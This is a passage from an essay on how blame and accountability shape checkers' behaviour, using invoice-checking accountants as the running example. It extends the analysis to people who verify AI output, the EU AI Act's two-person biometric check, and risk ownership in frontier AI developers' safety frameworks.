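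Fear of causing harm by acting may also lead doctors to treat patients less, as Gruber explains in MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?*, an article about obstetrics. This agrees with the threshold model, in which the direction of defensive behaviour depends on which mistake brings more blame.

### Why effort moves from looking to recording

An accountant can also reduce the blame for a missed error by keeping a record of following every step on the checklist. This record is a strong defence even if the accountant paid little attention to the steps, but writing it takes time that could have gone into reading the invoice.

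Suppose an accountant has ten minutes to check each invoice and gets 99 units of blame for missing a false one with no record to produce. The table shows three hypothetical ways to spend the time. The last column is the chance of missing a false invoice multiplied by the blame that remains after the accountant produces the record.

| Minutes looking | Minutes recording | Chance of missing a false invoice | Blame the record removes | Expected blame per false invoice |
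|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | None | 9.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 30% | 75% | 7.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 60% | 90% | 5.9 |

The accountant is safest spending eight minutes on the record, although they then miss six times as many false invoices as when they spend all ten minutes looking. Threatening harsher punishment wouldn't help, because doubling the blame for a miss doubles all three figures in the last column, and eight minutes of recording is still the safest choice. The office has to change how much protection a record gives instead.

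The nurses who signed for almost every double check seldom checked independently, so their signatures were not reliable evidence of independent checking. The signatures don't prove a defensive motive either, since the nurses may just have been busy. American bank regulators have a similar concern about records. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) reports Treasury officials as saying that current programmes against money laundering too often measure success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports. FinCEN (2026) has proposed a rule that would let banks concentrate their resources on higher-risk areas. The officials who receive the paperwork therefore doubt its value, but nobody can yet say whether the change would help banks catch more laundering.

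Forms can also influence the judgments people record on them. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* (Bonner and Majors, 2025) addresses this problem in auditing. If a form already has "low risk" filled in, for example, an auditor can leave it without explanation, but changing it may invite questions. Accepting the default is then quicker and easier to defend.

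There is still a good case for documentation. When someone passes an item, a record may be the only evidence that they checked it. Without one, a manager who discovers a missed invoice can't tell an honest mistake from neglect, and may blame a careful accountant. The Italian inspectors could ask banks to justify not reporting a transaction, and a bank without notes would have struggled to answer.

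The office should therefore ask for a short record that accountants can't easily produce without looking, such as digits copied from the supplier's contract. A paragraph saying that they "carefully reviewed all relevant documents" takes longer to write, but they can write it without opening any of them.

### Agreeing with others and defending one's own verdict

A verdict is easier to defend if it agrees with what powerful people think. Artinger and colleagues asked managers for examples of defensive decisions, and 19% of the examples involved giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager believed an external applicant would do a job better, but hired an internal one because superiors wanted it. A larger share, 35%, involved avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates. Checkers might therefore approve a doubtful item to keep the peace with the person who submitted it, even if no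 superior has an opinion.

In the advertising experiment in *Do the Right Thing*, the effect of accountability depended on the audience. Staff gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, then saw market research and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Among research and client-account staff, those who expected to justify their predictions gave the research more weight than those who did not. Among creative staff, those who expected to justify their predictions gave it less. Supervisors in research and client accounts tend to favour numbers, while those in creative departments tend to favour personal judgment, so both groups moved towards a style their own superiors would accept.

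Accountable participants relied more on their own judgment when the research was a poor guide to what consumers would like, so they weren't conforming blindly. But accountability also made them more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. A manager who takes a confident explanation as a sign of a careful check could easily be misled.

The experiment offers some hope for checks by two people. If one accountant answers to the finance director and the other to the head of purchasing, they have different people to please and may miss different false invoices. They will probably disagree more often, which is inconvenient in meetings but useful when either can stop a payment by flagging it.

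People also defend views they have formed themselves, sometimes before telling anybody. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) describes an experiment by Russo, Meloy and Wilks with 90 auditors from KPMG and 76 salespeople from a drug company. Participants chose between two options in several scenarios, such as which of two clients should have priority. Both groups interpreted new information in favour of the option they already preferred. Expecting to have to justify their decisions reduced this distortion a little among salespeople, but not among auditors.

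The auditors distorted information less than the salespeople to begin with, and seemed to behave as though somebody were always holding them accountable, which may be why adding more accountability had no effect. The auditors still distorted information, though, and participants didn't seem to notice that they were doing it. An accountant who decides early that an invoice looks fine may therefore explain away a changed bank account without intending to protect themselves.

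The accountant starts wanting to protect themselves once they have signed, because they then have a position to defend, like Tetlock's participants who took a stand first. The office can reduce this problem by having someone else re-examine a disputed invoice. It can also check for the problem by sending a sample of old invoices to both the original accountant and a colleague. If colleagues overturn verdicts far more often than the original accountants do, the original accountants are probably defending themselves or still have the blind spot that misled them the first time.

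### Refusing to sign and hiding mistakes

People can avoid blame for a decision by leaving it to somebody else. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis describe public officials who avoid making useful decisions, or do nothing, because they fear a personal loss. Some reviewers likewise declined to take part when journals asked them to sign their reports.

The Florida doctors could hardly refuse to work, but many found ways to reduce their exposure. After an allegation, they were more likely to leave the hospital where the alleged mistake had happened, and usually moved to a similar one. They also saw 9% fewer patients, a lasting fall that the claim itself can't explain, since a claim takes up only about three to five days of a doctor's work on average. Other doctors presumably saw those patients instead. In an accounts office, such avoidance could leave the total number of invoices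 checked unchanged, because willing colleagues would take on the difficult ones. Those colleagues' results would then look worse, making them seem careless.

People may also keep quiet about mistakes they have already made. An accountant who realises that yesterday's approval was wrong will certainly be blamed if they report it, but may escape blame if they say nothing. Artinger and colleagues cite research in which 85% of employees had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with their superiors. That figure covers all kinds of concerns, so it doesn't measure how many employees concealed an error.

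Their own survey asked managers eight questions about how their teams dealt with failure, including whether a team member who made an error "would be well advised to hide it". Managers whose teams dealt with failure more constructively reported fewer defensive decisions, but the correlation was modest (−0.31), so these differences between teams accounted for about a tenth of the variation. The survey can't show whether blame caused the defensive decisions, because managers who often act defensively might also create teams in which people hide their mistakes.

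### Making self-protection less necessary

Organisations can try to make honesty safer through a policy called just culture. Staff can report honest mistakes without punishment, but can still be penalised for recklessness or deliberate violations. American aviation has long used a similar approach. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator.

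Admitting a mistake under protected reporting must bring less blame, on average, than hiding it. If the office discovers one concealed miss in ten, and a discovered miss brings 99 units of blame, hiding a miss brings 9.9 units on average. An accountant who cares only about blame will confess only if confessing brings less than that, or under a tenth of the usual penalty. A small reduction for honesty won't be enough unless the office also gets better at finding mistakes. The protection should cover only the mistakes people report themselves, because if the office also stopped scoring misses it found by other means, it would remove much of the reason to check carefully.

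*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment, in which 315 managers in a large organisation responded to hypothetical situations. Defensive decisions increased when people felt unsafe admitting mistakes or taking risks in front of their team and their leader also did not seem authentic. An authentic leader made up for an unsafe team, but made no further difference when the team was already safe. This is causal evidence that the atmosphere matters, but it comes from responses to scenarios. The experiment didn't test a system for reporting errors or measure whether anybody found more of them. Defensive decisions also cost the organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue, according to what the paper describes as a first estimate.

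Questioning accountants before anybody knows whether an invoice was false also protects them from being judged in hindsight. Once a manager knows that an invoice was false, its oddities look like warnings the accountant should have noticed. Tetlock and Mellers warn that supervisors' beliefs about the outcome can influence how they judge the process. An early review avoids this, and an accountant who had good reasons for passing the invoice can point to that review later.

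Evidence from medicine suggests that a standard of good practice isn't enough to prevent defensive behaviour. American malpractice law requires patients to prove that a doctor departed from professional standards, yet doctors still practise defensively. This may be because the case is decided only after a patient has come to harm, and because even a doctor who wins must go through the lawsuit. The evidence is mixed on whether changing the standard affects how doctors practise. Carroll and colleagues cite one study in which changes to local standards affected heart and obstetric care, and another in which emergency doctors did not change their behaviour when the law began to require proof of gross negligence.

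The content of the standard matters too. Healthcare Dive quotes Frakes and Gruber on "safe harbour" guidelines, which would protect doctors who follow them. Guidelines that called for the care doctors would give if nobody could sue might produce results like those at the military hospitals. If the guidelines were based on current practice, they would include the unnecessary tests that doctors already order out of fear, and the effect would be uncertain. An office that writes its checking procedure by listing everything its accountants now do could likewise end up requiring unnecessary checks.

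Finally, the office can penalize the checker more for needless flags. To raise the accountant's threshold from 1% to 5%, it could either cut the blame for a miss from 99 to 19 or raise the blame for a needless flag from 1 to about 5.2. The first change weakens the accountant's reason to look, while the second strengthens it. Takáts proposed something similar for banks, which would pay a fee for every report. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that the fee discouraged needless reports without making banking more expensive overall. The proposal is theoretical, and the American evidence for it concerns the harm from fines rather than the benefit of fees.

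Penalizing people for every flag that proves needless would be risky in an office where misses seldom come to light. Accountants there may already flag too little, and a penalty would make them more reluctant. It would also punish good judgment, since most reasonable flags on borderline invoices turn out to be needless. The office could instead object only to flags that give no specific reason for suspicion. "The bank account changed last week" is a good reason to stop a payment, even if the supplier really has changed banks. If the flag reads only "Please review", the office could send the invoice back to the accountant to finish the check.

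## People who check AI output and own AI risks

In many offices, software now does the first check. For example, it marks each invoice as sound or suspicious, and an accountant confirms or overrules the result. Neither the prospect of blame nor a later check by a person changes the software's output, so accountability can improve the pair's work only through the accountant. Experiments since the 1990s have produced conflicting results on how well that works.

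### Automated aids in the cockpit

Skitka's report to NASA includes an experiment on how much people miss when a computer is also monitoring. Eighty students flew the same kind of simulated flight as the two-person crews, with 100 events to respond to. Half had the computerised aid, which again failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

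The students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who had the aid also responded correctly to more events overall than those who didn't (89 compared with 84). Ideally, accountability would reduce the new errors without losing that benefit.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 2000, which Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) describe in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*. Students again flew simulated flights with an imperfect aid. The researchers made some students, but not others, feel accountable for speed, accuracy or overall performance. Those accountable for accuracy or overall performance missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. They also checked the aid's information more often, but took no longer to respond.

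*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time misidentified more targets than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

Professional pilots did not respond in the same way. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports an experiment in which airline pilots flew a simulator with automated systems that sometimes failed. The experimenters told some pilots that they would monitor and record their performance and interview them afterwards about their use of the automation. They told the others that the data-collection computer had broken down, and made this believable by switching off the monitors and pointing the video camera away. The two groups performed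 about equally well.

Pilots may have felt accountable whatever the experimenters told them, as the KPMG auditors seemed to. Those who reported feeling more accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, and they missed fewer events. But the researchers found this pattern only when they looked through the results afterwards, and conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more. The pattern therefore doesn't show that an airline could get careless pilots to check by making them feel accountable.

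The pilots also "remembered" seeing readings they had expected but that never appeared. This is a problem for an office that asks accountants to explain their verdicts, because an accountant might sincerely remember comparing the bank account with the contract without having done so. The questioner should therefore have the log of opened documents to hand, though it can't prove that the accountant read them.

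### Telling people that they are responsible

An organisation that buys an AI system often just tells its staff that they remain responsible for the decisions. Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested such a message on 93 people, most of them psychology students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants and the participant chose five. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

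One group read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. A second group read that they should check all the relevant information because similar systems had made errors. A third group learned only how the dashboard worked.

The message about responsibility made people feel more responsible (3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64 in the third group), but they did not check significantly more. In the first task they opened an average of 10.5 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the third group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had read about errors opened 15.2. With only about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from responsibility, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

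None of the messages helped people choose better applicants. Every group already picked more than four of the five best on average, so there was little room for improvement. But people who opened more pages tended to choose better, which suggests checking was worthwhile.

The responsibility message met some of the conditions for useful accountability. Participants knew before they began that they would have to give reasons, and they didn't know what the questioner thought. The message didn't make them check more, perhaps because it didn't describe what could go wrong. The explanation of typical mistakes helped Skitka's flight crews more than instructions to verify did. An office could therefore show its accountants false invoices that the software passed, as well as telling them they are responsible.

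### Looking without noticing

*Lean back or lean in?* gives a further reason to doubt that feeling responsible is enough. In the experiment, 42 students inspected 320 images of circuit boards for about 90 minutes, either alone or after a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The robot's marks were complete for the first three-quarters of the session but then missed five defects. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

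Both groups spent the same time on each image and uncovered about 90% of it. They also rated their effort and sense of responsibility similarly. The researchers suspect that people who worked after the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. The evidence is not strong, since it depends on five defects and the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test.

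If the result is right, inattention matters even when the machine is very good. The robot marked about 95% of the defects, so it would miss 52 in every 1,000. People who searched as they did when working after the robot would find 34 of those 52 and miss 18. If they searched as well as they did when working alone, they would miss only 8. The robot and person together would still do much better than a person alone, who misses about 200, so a manager who saw only that improvement might not notice that inattention had more than doubled the number of missed defects.

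The experimenters didn't vary accountability, so nobody knows whether individual scores would have kept people attentive. Such scores would have to be based on planted errors, since time and clicks did not differ between the groups. Kupfer and colleagues suggest programming deliberate errors into AI systems and pointing them out when people miss them. In an accounts office, the software could occasionally mark an invoice known to be false as valid.

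### When accepting the AI's answer pays better

People may also accept an AI's answer because checking it costs them more than it gains them. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe the choice with a simple model. A person can accept the AI's answer, which is right with probability a, or work out their own, which is right with probability h. A right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one brings a penalty β, and working it out costs effort λ. The person does best by accepting the AI's answer when

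a ≥ h − λ / (γ + β).

Suppose an accountant who checks the work would be right 80% of the time, gains one unit for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and finds the effort of checking as bad as losing 0.2 units. The accountant should then accept the software's verdict if the software is right at least 70% of the time. Tripling the penalty raises that threshold to 75%, so in this model, making people answer for mistakes can reduce overreliance but not eliminate it, because checking still takes effort.

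Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus θ for people who work out the right answer themselves. A bonus of λ / h, or 0.25 units in this example, exactly cancels the advantage of deferring to a less accurate AI. They tested two kinds of bonus on 180 people who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or identify the photograph themselves.

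| Payment for a right answer | Accepted the AI's answer | Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p, however they got it | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it themselves | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it themselves when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced the number of answers people accepted from the AI. But many people who got a bonus for every photograph chose "solve" and then entered the answer they had just seen. Some may have agreed with it, but others said they did it for the money. An office that rewards accountants for "independent" verdicts could get the same result if the accountants see the software's verdict first.

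Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus improved accuracy and the general one reduced it. The differences are about one percentage point, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, which is far too small to establish with an ordinary test on groups of 60 people. The analysis gave some participants more weight than others, which may explain why it found such small differences highly significant. The targeted bonus looked more useful on photographs that people usually identify better than the AI does, where accuracy was 57% instead of 50%, but a larger experiment is needed to confirm even that difference.

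### Checking figures that an AI has extracted

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on a task closer to office work. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure below it that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants marked each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong.

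Half the participants could win a 75p bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the others. Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already trying as hard as they could, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. The kinds of error people missed support the first explanation, since extra effort is little help to someone who doesn't understand a reporting rule. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those that broke a reporting rule.

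The experiment also varied how much work it took to report an error. Some participants only had to mark a figure incorrect, while others also had to type the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more of the AI's errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. In signal detection terms, they seem to have required more evidence before flagging a figure, without becoming worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

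In many offices, accountants can pass an invoice with one click but must write an explanation to stop it. Requiring the same short piece of evidence for either decision, such as the last digits of the bank account number in the contract, would make accountants less tempted to pass invoices. This would take longer, so an office might require it only for a random sample of invoices and for large payments.

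Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI made fewer mistakes than people who liked it, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. The attitudes were measured a week before the task, so participants' performance couldn't have influenced their answers. But sceptics may differ in other ways, and only some of the participants answered the survey. Choosing checkers because they dislike AI would be premature, though a manager might reconsider giving the job to the person who likes the system most.

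### When there is too much to read

None of these experiments tested people who have to approve hundreds of items day after day, which is where AI can leave human checkers furthest behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise.

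The steady reversal rate is reassuring about the average change, but with twice as many changes, about twice as many were reversed. The rate also counts only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change, so code with an undiscovered fault looks the same as sound code. At Meta, naming a reviewer got changes reviewed sooner, but that result doesn't show what happens when every possible reviewer has twice as much to read.

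Suppose software prepares 500 payments a day and one named accountant has 400 minutes to approve them. If a proper check takes eight minutes, the accountant can check 50 payments and must pass the other 450 almost unread. If the accountant picks the 50 at random and catches 80% of the false payments among them, the overall catch rate is 8%. Blaming the accountant more harshly for each miss won't raise that rate much, because there is still only time to check 50 payments.

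The office could ask the accountant to check only 50 payments, chosen partly by risk and partly at random, and record that nobody checked the rest. The accountant might not catch a larger share of false payments than before, but managers could see how much risk they were taking. If the accountant's name appears on all 500, it looks as if a person approved every payment, and the accountant will probably get the blame when one proves false.

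### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Lack of authority has the same effect as lack of time. As the collective effort model predicts, if a manager will release a payment whatever the accountant finds, the accountant has no reason to check it carefully except to leave a record of having objected.

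Surveys give some support to Elish's idea. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people mainly blamed the driver for a crash in a partly automated car, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid it. Respondents may have thought that anyone who agrees to supervise a car accepts the blame for failing to do so.

But people may hold the human less responsible when AI does more of the work. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, participants read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew, the human's rated responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. In the descriptions, the human also had less authority when the AI did more, so a reviewer whose job description includes full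 authority might not be judged as leniently.

Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* offers a way to reconcile these results. In three studies with 628 people, blame depended on whether the human or the machine had violated a norm. In the third study, the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Naming somebody as the reviewer creates a norm that they should catch faults, which they violate when they miss one. If this pattern extends to organisations, blaming the reviewer may draw attention away from whoever chose the software or set the workload.

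Managers may also misjudge how much an operator contributes. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, measure this contribution as

H(X | Y) / H(X),

where X is the person's decision, Y is the machine's advice and H measures uncertainty. H(X) is how hard it is to predict the decision without knowing the advice, and H(X | Y) is how hard it remains once the advice is known. Someone who always follows the machine scores 0%, because the advice fully predicts what they will do. Someone who ignores the machine scores 100%.

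Douer and Meyer had 30 students sort items into intact and defective by the height of a rectangle, with help from an alert system. Another student sat behind each of them and watched. One system was about as good at the task as the students, and the other was much better. With the better system, an ideal operator would have contributed 12%, but the students contributed 49%. They overruled the system too often and so made more mistakes than necessary.

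When operators had the better system, their ratings of their own responsibility fell from 4.5 to 2.5 out of 7, while observers' ratings of the operators' responsibility fell only from 4.2 to 3.1. Observers therefore made less allowance for the quality of the system, although they did not overrate the operators' responsibility in every comparison. Douer and Meyer found more direct evidence in earlier research on a factory control room, where managers considered operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified.

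Checkers tend to overrule software that is more accurate than they are, and greater accountability could make this worse. An accountant who feels personally answerable might reject correct verdicts to show that they are doing something. An office should therefore count how often accountants wrongly overrule the software as well as how often they wrongly accept its verdicts.

### Jurors and radiologists who disagree with AI

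Radiologists can face blame in court for overruling an AI that was right. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem.

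2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that when the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had found, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient. When the AI had missed it too, 50.0% did, which was not significantly different from the 56.3% when the radiologist had used no AI. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient if the AI had found the cancer, compared with just under two-thirds if it had not.

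Some of this extra blame is reasonable, since a warning is a reason to look again, but it is a weaker reason if the AI often raises false alarms. Suppose one scan in 100 shows a bleed, and the AI flags 90% of scans with a bleed and 10% of those without. Only about one flag in 12 is correct. A radiologist who looks carefully and overrules most flags is therefore doing the job well, but a juror sees only the case in which the radiologist was wrong.

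Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to about a third. Real jurors hear much more about a case and discuss it with one another, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a court would decide. They are better evidence that people judge the same mistake differently depending on what an AI found.

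Extra blame for disagreeing can make a checker defer even when checking takes no effort. In the model of accepting or solving, suppose a right answer still earns the accountant one unit, while a mistake loses one unit if the accountant followed the software and two if the accountant overruled it. An accountant who is right 80% of the time then does best by accepting the answer of software that is right only 70% of the time. In the blame-threshold model, too, a larger penalty for ignoring a flag gives people more reason to pass it on regardless of what they see.

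Changing the order of work may help. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up in which a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Although the error was the same in both cases, participants sided with the patient more often if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, than if the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it.

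Reading first without AI is a form of blinding, so it should also make the radiologist's judgment more independent. It takes extra time, though, and a radiologist who has already judged a scan normal may defend that view when the AI disagrees. The jurors' opinions don't show whether reading twice finds more bleeds. To choose the method that is better for patients, a hospital would need to compare the two on scans with known answers.

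### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on a surveillance camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

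Article 12(3) requires these systems to log who took part in the verification, the time of each use, the database searched and the input that produced a match. Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027.

The rule meets some of the conditions for useful accountability, since it gives each match identifiable checkers and requires them to have the authority that a person in a moral crumple zone lacks. The word "separately" suggests that each should form their own judgment. But the article doesn't expressly forbid the second person from seeing the first one's verdict, and the Act's preamble allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. Both people start from the software's proposed match, so a convincing lookalike could mislead them both.

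Article 12(3) requires the log to identify the people involved, but not to show what evidence each examined, how confident each was or whether the match proved correct. A log with two names on every match could look like the hospital records in which two nurses had signed for almost every drug. The two-person rule also applies only before somebody acts on a match, so it doesn't help to find people whom the software failed to recognise.

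No published study has tested whether this rule makes verifiers more vigilant. An organisation could test this before the rule becomes binding by adding known false matches to its verifiers' work and telling only half of the verifiers that it will score them individually.

### Who owns the risk at an AI developer

Developers of the most advanced models have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. They can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to assigning responsibility for severe, large-scale risks at several levels of the organization.

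Under the Code, the risk owners are senior executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development. A different executive, who must not run those activities, supports and monitors how the company manages the risk. The board or another independent body oversees the whole process, and somebody else, such as the head of internal audit, provides assurance that it works. Companies also commit to giving these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

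This arrangement avoids some of the problems of naming a reviewer who can't change anything. An executive who runs product development can delay a release, and the commitment on resources addresses the shortage of time. The separate monitor matters because the same executive may gain from releasing early. Two people with different jobs are less likely to duplicate each other's work than two approvers with the same instructions, but each could still assume that the other has read the difficult part of a safety report.

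AI companies' safety frameworks differ in how clearly they identify who decides. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and had to share it with the board before going ahead. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and a committee of the board could reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework referred to the appropriate governance body, which makes a decision harder to trace to one person.

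Anthropic's arrangement had two people checking the same work, since both judged largely the same evidence. Responsibility was clearer under OpenAI's arrangement, but advisers who know that someone else will decide may examine a model less closely, and a chief executive may assume that the advisers have already found any serious problem. If each adviser wrote down an opinion before meeting the others and before learning what the chief executive wants, the record would show who had noticed what. Nobody has published a test of whether any of these arrangements makes people more careful.

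Individual scores would be hard to produce for executives who own AI risks. An accountant may see 80 false invoices in a year or two, while a company releases only a few major models and may never learn how close one came to causing a disaster. A release that goes well is weak evidence of good judgment, since a careless decision would usually have gone well too. The board therefore has to rely mostly on process accountability, which means judging executives on how they make decisions. The risk is that they learn to write impressive safety reports without making better decisions.

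The board could get some information about outcomes by breaking the decision into smaller judgments that it can check. For example, it could ask each adviser to predict how a model will perform in upcoming outside tests, then compare the predictions with the results. It could also have an independent team plant a serious flaw in a practice safety report and record which reviewers find it.
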